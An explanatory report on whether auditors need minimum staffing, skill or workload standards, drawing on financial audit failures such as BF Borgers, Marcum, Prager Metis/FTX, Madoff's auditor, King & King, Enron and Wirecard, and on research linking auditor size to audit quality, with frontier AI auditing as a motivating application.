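# Minimum Capacity and Staffing Standards for Auditors of Complex Systems

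## What does it mean for an auditor to have enough capacity?

In an audit, an outside body examines whether a company's claims, controls or systems meet stated criteria, then reports its conclusion. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a listed company's accounts, in which management prepares the financial statements and an accounting firm checks them and publishes an opinion. Other auditors examine consumer products, food supply chains, information security and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The auditor is the organisation that does the work, the auditee is the company or system it examines, and an engagement is a single audit with its own team, budget and deadline.

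Under *AS 1000* (2024), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)'s general standard for auditors of US-listed companies, the auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. This means a high level of confidence, short of certainty, that they contain roughly no error or fraud large enough to matter to a reader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. Under its proposal, auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The paper uses "evaluation" more broadly, to mean any measurement of a model's or company's characteristics. For example, running a model through a set of hacking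 tasks and publishing the score is evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone uses the score to decide whether the developer's claim holds.

The auditee usually pays for the audit, but mostly other people rely on the result. In financial auditing, the company chooses its auditor, pays it and can fire it. In *Accounting's Big Lie*, the Project On Government Oversight treats this arrangement as the profession's central defect. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessment organisations are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the developers they assess. Shareholders, bondholders and lenders rely on audits of accounts, while users, investors, insurers and policymakers rely on assessments of AI.

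These outsiders cannot see how well the auditor did the job. The working papers stay confidential, and a clean opinion reads much the same whether the team worked 500 hours or 5,000. Waiting doesn't help much either, because a company may stay out of trouble even if the audit was poor, simply because there was nothing to find. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after buying it; car repair is the usual example. Simunic and Stein (1986) argue in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that readers of accounts therefore rely on the one thing they can observe, the auditor's brand name. That would explain why a company content with its local accountant often moves to a well-known national firm when it first sells shares to the public.

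Directors on audit committees, the board committees that appoint the auditor, are closer to the work, but they too judge partly by what they can see. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) found in *The State of Audit Quality* that an auditor's skill at communicating with management and the committee affects its selection about as much as the accuracy of its opinions. Many large audit firms publish quality reports about themselves, but the PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) notes that these rarely describe individual engagements and can't be compared, because each firm defines its figures in its own way. The PCAOB wrote in its earlier proposal of the same title that firms have little incentive to do better. If readers can't check the auditor's resources, a regulator might set a minimum, but it is hard to say what that minimum should measure.

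### Size, staffing, specialisation and skill

Capacity means the people, hours, money and equipment an auditor can use. Competence is those people's knowledge and skill with the system being audited. The PCAOB counts familiarity with the auditee's industry as part of competence and wants competence measured "both qualitatively and quantitatively". Independence is freedom from interests that would bias the auditor's conclusion. The PCAOB tests independence in appearance as well as in fact, so an auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt its impartiality.

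A capacity standard requires an auditor to have a stated minimum of staff, time, experience or resources before it may audit. Such a rule could apply to size, staffing, specialisation or technical skill. Size is the whole organisation's headcount, revenue or number of clients. Staffing is who works on a given engagement, for how many hours, and how senior and busy they are. Specialisation is how much of the auditor's experience lies in one industry or one type of system. Technical skill is the ability to carry out the particular tests needed for the auditee.

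Suppose a bank values a large book of derivatives with a pricing model that its own staff wrote, and four auditors bid for the engagement. The first employs 5,000 people but would send two trainees for two weeks, neither of whom has any experience of banks. The second has 30 staff and would send twelve of them for three months, but they normally audit shops and charities. The third is a partnership of six that audits only small banks, can spare one person for a few days, and has never tested a pricing model. The fourth is a mathematician working alone, who could rebuild the model from scratch but has two free days and no experience of banking. Each has one of the four properties and lacks the other three, so a rule that set a minimum for only one property would admit an unsuitable auditor.

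In real firms, too, specialisation appears to matter separately from size. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, a study in the PCAOB's research programme, covers only the US operations of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. Clients whose lead partner specialised in their industry were less likely to restate their accounts (correct them after publication), though only where the audit was difficult. This is an association, and partners do not get their clients at random, but it suggests that hiring a big firm does not ensure that the right person leads the audit.

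AI audits require several kinds of technical skill. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) match different audits to different people: compliance auditors for a developer's governance, security professionals for its defences, machine-learning engineers for benchmark tests, and experts in fields such as biology or chemistry, alongside machine-learning experts, for attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Few organisations employ all of these people. Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to fill the gaps for some years, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. Stein and colleagues also list access to evidence as a requirement separate from resources and competence, since even an expert team can't properly assess documents and models it isn't allowed to examine.

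### The firm, the engagement and the market

Capacity can run short at the level of the firm, the engagement or the individual auditor. A firm falls short when it does not employ enough people with the right skills for the clients it has taken on. An engagement can be short of resources even when the firm has plenty. Detzen and Gold (2021) point out in *The different shades of audit quality* that each auditee is different and carries different risks. The resources needed for reasonable assurance therefore vary from one engagement to the next, and a firm-wide total cannot show whether a particular team had enough. Detzen and Gold also describe firms whose cost controls conflict with their quality goals, which leaves individual auditors to resolve the conflict on the spot.

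The metrics that the PCAOB drew up in 2024 reflect this difference between levels. Going Concern's *Big 4 Firms Fight Against Metrics That Would Reveal the Workloads* lists among them the hours of partners and managers relative to junior staff, the average weekly hours of senior people, annual training hours, and years of experience. The PCAOB wanted some of these, such as the share of senior hours, for both the whole firm and individual engagements, because a firm-wide average can hide an overloaded partner. For example, partners at a hypothetical firm might average 45 hours a week while one of them works 75 in the month when the largest client's accounts fall due.

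The market as a whole can also lack capacity, even if every auditor in it is properly staffed. In 2024, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, concluded that the supply of capable AI evaluators lagged behind the pace of AI. Brundage and colleagues write that whether a market has enough auditors depends on the number of clients and audits, the breadth and depth of each audit, and the number of qualified people. They estimated that specialised organisations working on frontier AI safety evaluation had only a few hundred staff in early 2026. They judged that if every frontier developer had asked for an audit at the highest level of assurance, the field could not have met the demand at once, though it could probably have covered the lower levels.

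The remedies for a shortage of capacity differ depending on whether the engagement, the firm or the market is short, and they can work against one another. A partner can move people between engagements and a firm can hire, but a market grows only as fast as new people train and new organisations enter. A strict minimum for each firm might even shrink the market. NTIA anticipated that demand for AI audit teams that were both qualified and strictly independent could exceed supply, and that looser requirements would bring in more auditors but perhaps make audits less effective.

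### Discovering a breach and reporting it

All of this assumes that more capacity makes for better audits, which needs an account of what a better audit is. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, gave the most influential one in 1981. She defined audit quality as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out:

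audit quality = P(discover the breach) × P(report it, once discovered)

Capacity and competence mainly affect whether an auditor discovers a problem, since a team can miss one if it lacks the time to read the records or the skill to see what is wrong in them. Independence mainly affects whether the auditor reports the problem, because it must be willing to publish findings against the wishes of whoever pays the fee. The review article *External Audit Quality* likewise ties the definition to competence and independence. DeAngelo used the definition to argue that larger firms audit better because they have more to lose if caught cheating, but Simunic and Stein objected that her argument left the link between size and discovery very vague.

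An auditor that discovers a breach with probability 0.4 and reports what it discovers with probability 0.9 has an audit quality of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If it audits 1,000 companies, of which 100 have a material breach, it discovers 40 of the breaches and reports 36. Perfect independence would raise the reporting probability to 1, so the auditor would report all 40 and its quality would rise to 0.40, but it would still miss the other 60. Doubling the discovery probability to 0.8, with reporting left at 0.9, would double quality to 0.72.

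The product can never exceed the smaller of its two factors, so independence cannot make up for missing skill, or skill for missing independence. A highly skilled auditor with discovery at 0.9 and reporting at 0.4 scores the same 0.36. Improving the weaker factor raises quality more. At the starting point above, with discovery at 0.4 and reporting at 0.9, an extra 0.1 of discovery adds 0.09 to quality, while an extra 0.1 of reporting adds only 0.04.

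The same figures can be used to calculate how much a clean opinion should reassure its reader. Simunic and Stein treat an audit as a statistical test that readers use to update their estimate of the chance that the accounts contain a material error. Before the audit, that chance was 10%. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, it gives clean opinions to the 900 sound companies and to the 64 whose breaches it missed or kept quiet about, so a reader holding a clean opinion still faces a chance of 64 in 964, or 6.6%. Perfect independence would lower this to about 6.3%, and doubling the discovery rate would lower it to 3.0%.

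In practice, an auditor's ability and its independence are not always easy to separate. An auditor anxious to keep a client may look less hard and so find fewer problems, however skilled it is, and one that barely understands the auditee's system is easier to talk out of a finding. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) examined allegations against auditors in 141 enforcement cases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and 153 investor lawsuits that courts had not dismissed. The most common charge was failure to gather sufficient competent evidence, in 200 cases. Inadequate planning and supervision came up in 126 and lack of independence in 122, and many cases included several charges. Most of these cases were settled, so the counts record what lawyers and regulators alleged, and they don't show how often auditors gathered too little evidence because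 they had too few hours and how often because they were unwilling to look.

Later researchers have wanted a less binary measure of audit quality than whether the auditor reports a breach. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, define higher audit quality as "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which makes it a matter of degree and partly dependent on the auditee's own reporting systems. DeAngelo's definition is still more useful for thinking about capacity because it separates the auditor's ability from its willingness.

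### Rules on inputs and rules on outcomes

A regulator cannot observe either probability. It can regulate what goes into an audit, by requiring a certain number of staff, hours or qualifications, or it can attach consequences to the outcome, through inspections of finished work and liability for failed audits. Velury, Knechel and colleagues (2013) sort the research indicators of audit quality similarly, but add process as a category between inputs and outcomes.

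Input rules let an authority count staff and check certificates before the auditor starts, which matters most where a missed fault would do great or irreversible harm. But these checks cover only the auditor's resources, and nobody yet knows what it will find. Brundage and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to work towards it at the expense of what it was meant to measure. An auditor that must employ fifty people can meet the rule by filling forty of the posts with inexperienced staff. An input rule also rests on the regulator's guess about how much is enough, and nothing in the rule will reveal whether that guess is wrong.

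Outcome rules avoid that guess by leaving the auditor free to choose its own mix of people and methods and penalising it for poor work. But most poor work never comes to light. Detzen and Gold report that the measured rate of audit failure is very low and that the true rate is unknown, since most lawsuits settle out of court and the SEC may lack the resources to pursue every case. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined 533 cases of corporate misreporting and found that the SEC had charged the auditor in 93, or 17%. They note that auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every fraud, so nobody can say whether 17% is too few. Still, a penalty that arrives years later, and in a minority of cases, gives an auditor little reason to pay for another month's work.

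Regulators use both kinds of rule because each covers some of what the other misses. Statistical evidence also supports using both. Rajgopal and colleagues tested fourteen common measures of audit quality against the six most frequent allegations in their cases. Restatements, an outcome, predicted all six. The share of a client's total fees paid for the audit itself, which the researchers class as an input, predicted five, and higher shares were associated with fewer allegations.

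AI auditing has so far produced few outcomes that a regulator could learn from, so early rules tend to focus on inputs. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting organisations based partly on their credentialed staff. They also suggest checking outcomes without waiting for a disaster, by having a separate auditor repeat the audit with the same access.

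## Which financial audits failed because the auditor lacked people or skill?

When a regulator punishes an auditor, it often publishes what the working papers contained, who led the work and how many other clients that person had. In five such cases, four American and one British, the auditor looks too small, too busy or too inexperienced for the work it accepted. Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron and EY's audits of Wirecard also failed, though both firms had tens of thousands of staff.

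All seven cases are known failures, so they can't show whether small auditors fail more often than large ones. Suppose that 1% of auditors do disastrous work, whatever their size, and that a country has 1,000 small auditors and 50 large ones. About ten of the disasters would then come from small auditors and at most one or two from large ones, even though size made no difference. Regulators also publish nothing about six-person firms that do good audits, so we can't learn from these cases how often small auditors do well. The cases can show how a shortage of people or skill leads to missed work, and whether a minimum standard would have kept the auditor out. Even on these points the evidence is limited, because most of these auditors settled without admitting the findings, and the regulators were writing to justify a penalty.

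### Too many clients

BF Borgers, an accounting firm in Lakewood, Colorado, had 80 public-company clients in 2019 and 168 two years later, while the number of people leading its audits rose from three to four. According to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), one of the four was responsible for 147 audits in a year. If that person spent 2,500 hours that year solely on those audits, each would have had an average of 17 hours of the leader's time.

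Audits of US public companies also need an engagement quality review, in which an experienced person outside the audit team checks the team's main judgements before the auditor signs. Two people did about 96% of these reviews at BF Borgers, one covering 103 audits and the other 74. The inspectors thought that neither knew enough about auditing for the role, and that one also knew too little about accounting and financial reporting. The two reviewers shared a login, which the partners whose work they reviewed could also use.

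PCAOB inspectors reviewed parts of ten BF Borgers audits and concluded that in all ten the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence. At one technology company, the team tested revenue only by comparing it with the previous year's figure and checking some of it against the company's own information system. At another company, nobody tested whether the money that customers supposedly owed existed. In a third audit, the team carried out many of its procedures after the firm had issued its report. The PCAOB picks audits that look risky, so these results don't show how often the firm's audits failed overall. It wrote only that some of the deficiencies "may have resulted" from the growth in clients and workload, but it found that BF Borgers had no appropriate process for checking whether it had enough capacity before accepting a client.

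The SEC (2024) later found a more serious problem than overwork: from January 2021 to June 2023, staff copied working papers from earlier engagements, changed the dates and passed them off as new, on the instructions of the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. One employee signed off electronically as the staff auditor, the partner and the reviewer within seconds, according to *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, a summary of the order by the law firm Hamilton & Associates Law Group. BF Borgers's work for 369 clients went into their public filings, and the SEC found that at least 75% of these relied on audits or reviews that broke the standards. The firm paid $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it.

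BF Borgers was doing poor work before it grew. According to Hamilton & Associates, the PCAOB's 2017 report on the firm found deficiencies in all seven audits it examined, when the firm had only about 72 clients. The firm may have taken on more than 300 clients because it never meant to audit them properly. By its own filings it had about 50 staff, and honest audits of that many clients would have been close to impossible with so few people. The staff shortage was therefore real, even if the firm's problems didn't start with it.

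A limit on the number of audits per partner would have barred most of these engagements years before the SEC acted. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in eight of nine audits in 2019, yet the firm's client list kept growing. Their criticisms of the firm's quality control stayed confidential at first, because US law lets the PCAOB publish such criticisms only if the firm fails to address them within twelve months. Canada's audit regulator acted a little sooner than the SEC. It barred the firm from new public-company audits in Canada, made it give up two existing ones and required an outside reviewer for the rest (CPAB, 2024).

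Such a limit would need a definition of "partner". The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) calls Borgers the firm's "sole audit partner". The PCAOB counted four, because it included anyone with primary responsibility for an audit, whether or not they owned a share of the firm.

Marcum was a much bigger firm, with over 370 partners and 2,300 employees in mid-2022, according to an SEC order against one of its leaders, but it still ran short of people. During 2020 and 2021 investors put large sums into special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shells that list on a stock exchange to raise cash and then look for a private business to merge with. Marcum audited over 400 of the more than 860 SPACs that listed in those two years. The PCAOB (2023) found that the firm issued 228 audit reports for public companies in 2020 and 741 in 2021. Its largest office,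 New York, went from 13 partners to 16 in the first half of 2021. Marcum hired faster from July, but by then the hours each partner worked had jumped.

A SPAC that has not yet merged owns little except cash in a trust account, so Marcum's problem was mostly how many SPAC clients it had, not how complicated they were. Some of the accounting was still difficult, and many SPACs had to correct their accounts in 2021 after SEC staff questioned how they had treated the warrants (rights to buy shares later) sold to investors. The PCAOB found that Marcum's quality controls did not ensure that teams consulted experts on complex issues.

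The SEC (2023) found violations in 25% to 50% of the audits it reviewed, depending on the standard, and in nearly all of them for certain standards. Teams did too little risk assessment and documentation, and partners did too little supervision. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cites Marcum Partner for Audit Failures, Paltry SPAC Reviews* (2024) reports a separate SEC allegation that a partner who led 240 audits failed to supervise 204 of them properly and authorised the release of scores of audits without reviewing key parts of the work.

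Marcum paid the SEC $10 million and agreed to limits on the number and type of new clients it could accept. The settlement also required Marcum to appoint a chief quality officer and set up a committee to oversee its audit practice, according to the PCAOB's *Imposing $3 Million Fine and Requiring First-Ever Changes to Supervisory Structure*.

Marcum is the clearest failure of capacity among the seven cases. Neither regulator accused the firm of fabricating its audits, and the PCAOB cited unmanageable partner workloads as a separate finding. But the SEC also said that the firm's growth had exposed existing weaknesses in quality control that went beyond its SPAC work, so extra partners might not have been enough. The SEC's order noted that Marcum Asia, which Marcum half owned, relied on Marcum for client acceptance, internal inspections and quality reviews, so the same weaknesses could have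 affected that firm too. No plausible minimum headcount would have excluded a firm with 370 partners, but a cap on each partner's workload would have forced it to turn away many of the SPACs.

### Too little knowledge of the client's business

Prager Metis audited FTX, which Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis Settles SEC Charges for Faulty FTX Audits* describes as once one of the world's largest crypto trading platforms. CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) lists the auditor as the 59th-ranked US accounting firm. The firm issued two audit reports on FTX between February 2021 and April 2022. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a judge later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud.

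The SEC alleged that Prager Metis accepted FTX as a client without adequately assessing whether it had the competence and resources for the job, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Prager Metis to Pay $1.95 Million to Settle SEC Charges*. The complaint said the partner in charge did not understand what FTX was or how the crypto markets worked. The SEC also alleged that, in its "rush to accept FTX", the firm put together a team that as a whole lacked the competence, experience and knowledge to do the audits.

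According to the complaint, as summarised in FX News Group's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M to settle SEC charges for negligence*, the most serious consequence was that the auditor failed to understand the extra risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda Research, a crypto hedge fund that Bankman-Fried also controlled. FTX's software allowed Alameda, unlike ordinary customers, to run up a negative balance, and billions of dollars of customers' deposits ended up at Alameda. Someone who knew how exchanges work would have asked early on what Alameda owed and whether it traded on the same terms as everyone else. A competent team might still not have uncovered the fraud, since FTX's managers might well have lied in reply, but a team that didn't know the relationship was dangerous had little chance of asking about it.

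Prager Metis paid $745,000 over the FTX audits without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Prager Metis CPAs, LLC* (2024). It also agreed to hire an outside consultant and accept restrictions on new audit clients. The $1.95 million figure reported in the press and announced by the SEC (2024) includes a separate action over violations of independence rules. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl calls the FTX fine insubstantial, and it is small compared with the billions that investors lost.

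The SEC describes this as a failure of competence. The firm ranks 59th in the country, so it would pass any likely test of size, and nothing in the complaint suggests that its partners had 147 clients each. Professional standards already required it to consider its own competence before accepting the work. A stricter version of that rule would probably have achieved little, because the firm would still have been judging itself with a fee at stake. Requiring an outside body to confirm that somebody on the team had audited an exchange or a broker before might have helped. But few accounting firms had any experience of crypto exchanges in 2021, so such a rule could have left FTX with hardly anyone to hire.

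### Small firms with one very large client

Friehling & Horowitz, a firm in the New York suburb of New City, audited Bernard Madoff's brokerage. According to *The Madoff Case*, the firm consisted of one active accountant, a retired partner of 78 who lived in Florida, and a part-time secretary. The brokerage claimed to hold tens of billions of dollars for its customers but was running the largest known Ponzi scheme, in which money from new investors pays the supposed returns of earlier ones.

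The SEC (2009) alleged that David Friehling, the active accountant, had pretended to audit Madoff's brokerage from 1991 to 2008. The basic test in such an audit is to check with an independent party that the customers' securities exist. *SEC charges Madoff auditors with fraud* (Langton, 2009) reports the SEC's allegations that Friehling never did this, and that he only pretended to check a few accounts and did not document what he found. He also had money with his client. According to Hamilton (2009), the SEC complaint described withdrawals from accounts at Madoff's firm in the names of Friehling and his family.

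Friehling pleaded guilty to criminal charges in November 2009 but maintained he had not known about the Ponzi scheme. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention. In the civil case, he and his firm agreed to permanent injunctions (SEC, *Madoff Auditors Consent to Partial Judgment Imposing Permanent Injunctions*, 2009). The AICPA, the main US professional body for accountants, expelled him.

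The firm lacked capacity, since one person could never have audited a brokerage of that supposed size, but it's hard to call this the cause of the failure. Friehling signed reports on audits he had not done, for a client that held his family's savings, so ten more staff under him might have made no difference.

A minimum headcount would still have barred the engagement if somebody had enforced it, but nobody was checking. The AICPA runs a programme in which accountants review one another's audit work. *Selling Your Soul for $186,000 a year* (2009) reports that Friehling & Horowitz avoided it by declaring in writing every year for 15 years that it performed no audits. Yet the firm's name and signature appeared on Madoff's published accounts, and anyone who had compared those accounts with the declarations would have seen the contradiction. Because a dishonest auditor won't volunteer for a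 check, enforcing a minimum standard in a case like this has to start from the auditee's filings and work back to the auditor.

King & King, a small London firm, also had one client much larger than itself. The GFG Alliance is a group of steel, aluminium and energy companies that have common owners and are linked to the businessman Sanjeev Gupta. It does not publish accounts for the whole group, so outsiders have to piece its finances together from each company's accounts. City A.M.'s *UK watchdog launches probe into tiny accountancy firm King & King* reported that the firm had recently audited more than 60 of these companies, with combined revenues of over £2.5 billion. King & King had two chartered accountants and one other licensed professional.

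The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) concluded its case against King & King on 23 June 2026. According to the FRC's *Sanctions against King & King and Mr Milankumar Patel* (2026), the firm accepted more than 140 GFG audits between 2018 and 2020, and one partner, Milankumar Patel, signed every report. That is nearly one audit a week for three years. The FRC examined four of the audits and found failures in planning, risk assessment, the testing of income and expenses, and the assessment of whether the companies could stay in business.

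The FRC calls these failures a "symptom" of King & King's financial dependence on GFG companies, which provided more than 30% of the firm's income in its 2020 financial year and more than 40% the year after. It fined the firm £70,000, reduced to £52,000 because the firm settled. Patel must pay £326,184, most of it repayment of what he had gained, and may not do statutory audit work for three years.

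The FRC therefore attributes the failures to a lack of independence, and there is no reason to doubt it. But one would also expect thin planning and weak risk assessment from a partner who had to sign an audit almost every week, and the FRC's notice does not discuss whether he had time to do them properly. The two explanations are hard to separate because both follow from the firm's size. A client that pays £500,000 a year provides half the income of an auditor with revenue of £1 million, but only 0.05% of the income of one with revenue of £1 billion. The small auditor has too few staff for that client and also can't afford to lose it. A minimum size for auditors of large groups would have dealt with both problems. The FRC has in effect applied such a rule to this firm alone, by barring it for two years from new appointments at private companies with high turnover.

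### Very large auditors

Arthur Andersen employed about 85,000 people when its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron, an American energy trader, had reported revenue of $101 billion for 2000. It had used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. When it corrected the accounts in November 2001, it removed almost $600 million of the profit it had reported since 1997.

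Andersen had noticed some of the problems. In its audit for 1997, it proposed $51 million in corrections, nearly half of the $105 million profit Enron reported that year. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen signed anyway on the grounds that the amount was not material. A few years later Carl Bass, an accounting expert in the Andersen group that advised audit teams on difficult questions, objected to how Enron accounted for some of its partnerships. Andersen's Enron audit team went ahead anyway, and in March 2001 the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

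Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The total was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so by the measure the FRC applied to King & King, Andersen hardly depended on Enron. But the fees were a large share of the income of Andersen's Houston office, and the lead partner's career depended on them. At a meeting in February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to do so.

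Under DeAngelo's definition, Andersen's weakness was its willingness to report. Enron did hide things, and Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld important information about one of the partnerships. But on several questions Andersen had the staff and expertise to see what was wrong, and the people who wanted to keep the client prevailed. No capacity standard would have barred Andersen from auditing Enron. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, by which time Andersen had nearly ceased to exist.

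Scholl points out that the failed firm's clients had left, the kind of loss DeAngelo expected to keep large auditors honest. Scholl argues that this threat has since weakened because governments, fearing that too few large accounting firms would remain, have chosen not to let another one fail.

EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company in the country's main share index, for about a decade and approved its accounts for every year up to 2018. In June 2020, when EY had roughly 300,000 staff worldwide, it refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard said that trustees were holding €1.9 billion for it in Philippine bank accounts, but the money almost certainly never existed. The company filed for insolvency within days of EY's refusal.

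To check that a company has money in a bank, an auditor writes to the bank and has the reply sent straight back, so that the client can't tamper with it. Trainees learn this early. The *Financial Times* reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not do this for a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have large sums, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. EY's defence was that people at several institutions had set out to deceive it in an elaborate fraud. This defence has some merit, since the forgers later produced false bank documents too. But Wirecard's supervisory board hired another large firm, KPMG, for a special investigation, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not get adequate evidence for the balances. KPMG already knew what the press had alleged, but its report still suggests that an auditor who insisted on proper evidence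 could have found that there was none.

In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000, fined five individual auditors, and banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest organisations. A lack of people or technical skill explains little of the failure, because the step that failed was simple and cheap. EY's auditors seem to have trusted a successful client too readily, though it is hard to tell from the outside whether they were careless or reluctant to press the client. EY would have met any minimum staffing or skill standard that a regulator might plausibly have set.

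### Which minimum would have barred which auditor?

| Auditor and client | People or workload | Main cause | What else contributed | Would a minimum have barred it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friehling & Horowitz: Madoff | One active accountant | Fraud by the auditor | Independence, capacity | Yes, a minimum headcount, if anyone had enforced it |
| BF Borgers: hundreds of public companies | 147 audits under one person | Fraud by the auditor | Capacity, competence of reviewers | Most of the engagements, through a workload cap |
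| Marcum: SPACs | 741 audit reports in a year; 240 audits led by one partner | Capacity | Older weaknesses in quality control | Many of the engagements, through a workload cap |
| Prager Metis: FTX | A mid-sized firm with no grasp of crypto markets | Competence | Haste to win the client | Perhaps, if an outside body had checked experience |
| King & King: GFG Alliance | Three licensed professionals; over 140 audits signed by one partner | Independence | Probably capacity | Yes, a minimum size or a workload cap |
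| Arthur Andersen: Enron | About 85,000 staff | Independence | Concealment by the client | No |
| EY: Wirecard | About 300,000 staff | Lack of care in gathering evidence | Fraud by the client | No |

Of the seven auditors, only Marcum failed mainly because it had too few people for its clients, and only Prager Metis failed mainly because it lacked the skill. Yet some kind of minimum standard might have kept out five of the seven, or at least shortened their client lists, because a rule can exclude an auditor for being too small even when its main problem is a dishonest owner.

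Which of these firms a minimum standard would have excluded depends on what it measured. A rule requiring every auditor of a large or listed company to employ at least 20 professionals would have excluded Friehling & Horowitz and King & King, but probably not BF Borgers, which had a staff of about 50. A higher minimum might have excluded BF Borgers, but it would also have excluded many other firms of that size and still admitted Marcum. A cap of 30 audits a year per partner would have affected a different set of firms. One partner at BF Borgers had 147, and Patel was signing more than 40 a year at King & King. At Marcum, one partner oversaw 75 public companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*. The cap would have missed Friehling, who had too few people but not too many clients, and it would not ensure that a partner understands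 crypto.

In the United States, a regulator could apply such a cap using information it already has. Since 2017, auditors have had to file a form for each audit report on a public company, naming the partner in charge. CFA Institute's *SPAC Audits* (2023) used these public forms to work out the workloads of partners at Marcum and at Withum, another firm with many SPAC clients. But the form gives only a name, so a firm under pressure could spread its audits on paper among colleagues who barely look at them. At BF Borgers, a single employee was already signing as three different people. The regulator would have to check the names against time records and against the people the client actually met.

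## Do larger, less busy and more specialised auditors do better work?

Finding out how often small, busy or inexperienced auditors do poor work requires studying ordinary audits as well as notorious ones. Accounting researchers have compared many thousands of audits, judging their quality by signs in the client's accounts or the auditor's report.

Researchers most often judge audit quality by the size of a client's abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that a company has earned or owes but has not yet received or paid in cash, and they leave room for judgement and so for manipulation. Researchers predict a company's accruals from figures such as its sales growth, equipment and profitability. They treat the difference between actual and predicted accruals, usually expressed as a percentage of total assets, as a sign of errors that a good auditor would have corrected. This measure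 is crude. *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?* (Minutti-Meza, 2010) cites a test in which another researcher added small manipulations to company accounts, and a standard accruals model detected them in fewer than 12% of the samples.

Some researchers measure audit quality by counting going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns that a client may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor that issues more of them is presumably less afraid of its clients, though it may also be too pessimistic. Other researchers count restatements, which are more direct evidence of a bad audit but are rare and leave out errors that nobody found.

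### The size of the firm

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) explains why larger firms have more to lose from a dishonest audit. An auditor that already knows a client can earn more from it than a newcomer could, and the client can threaten to take that income away. But an auditor that gives in risks losing its other clients too if anyone finds out. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and would lose all of them if exposed. If it refuses to give in to one client, it loses that client and keeps the other *n* − 1. If it gives in, it keeps all *n* unless someone exposes it. Giving in is therefore more profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 1/*n*, which is 20% for an auditor with five clients and 0.2% for one with 500.

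This argument is about the auditor's willingness to report a problem, and it doesn't depend on how many people work on the audit. Even if large firms do audit better, a small firm wouldn't necessarily improve by hiring more people.

Clients of the largest audit firms have cleaner-looking accounts than other companies. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) compared the two groups, using ordinary regression to adjust for other differences between them. Cready (2020), in *The “Big N” Audit Quality Kerfuffle*, reworked their figures and put the difference in abnormal accruals at 1.79% of assets, or $17.9 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. The largest firms' clients also seemed to raise capital more cheaply, by 0.37 percentage points a year, although the data were compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.71.

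Large and small auditors are hard to compare because large auditors have larger clients. In US data for 2004 to 2013, the median client of a Big Four firm had assets of about $725 million, while the median client of other auditors had about $62 million. Small companies tend to have erratic accruals whoever audits them. A regression can adjust for size, but only by assuming that accruals change with size in some regular way, and the result depends heavily on that assumption when the two groups overlap so little in size.

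Matching avoids part of this problem. For each Big Four client, researchers look for a company of similar size, profitability and debt that uses a smaller auditor. They discard companies without a match and compare the pairs. Companies alike in every respect are hard to find, so many researchers use all these traits to estimate how likely each company was to hire a Big Four firm, then pair companies with similar probabilities. This method is called propensity score matching. If two companies each had a 60% chance of hiring a Big Four firm and only one did, a difference between their accounts is more plausibly due to the auditor. Matching controls only for traits that researchers can observe. If honest managers prefer well-known auditors, matching on size and profit won't remove the effect of their honesty.

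Lawrence and his co-authors matched clients of large audit firms with similar clients of smaller ones and found no statistically significant difference in accruals, the cost of capital or the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. They concluded that the large firms' apparent advantage mostly reflected the kinds of clients they had.

DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) replied in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* that the answer depends on how researchers match companies. Researchers must choose which traits to include, how similar a pair must be, and whether one company can be matched with several others. DeFond et al. tried random combinations of these choices with four measures of audit quality. Most combinations showed an advantage for large audit firms on most of the measures.

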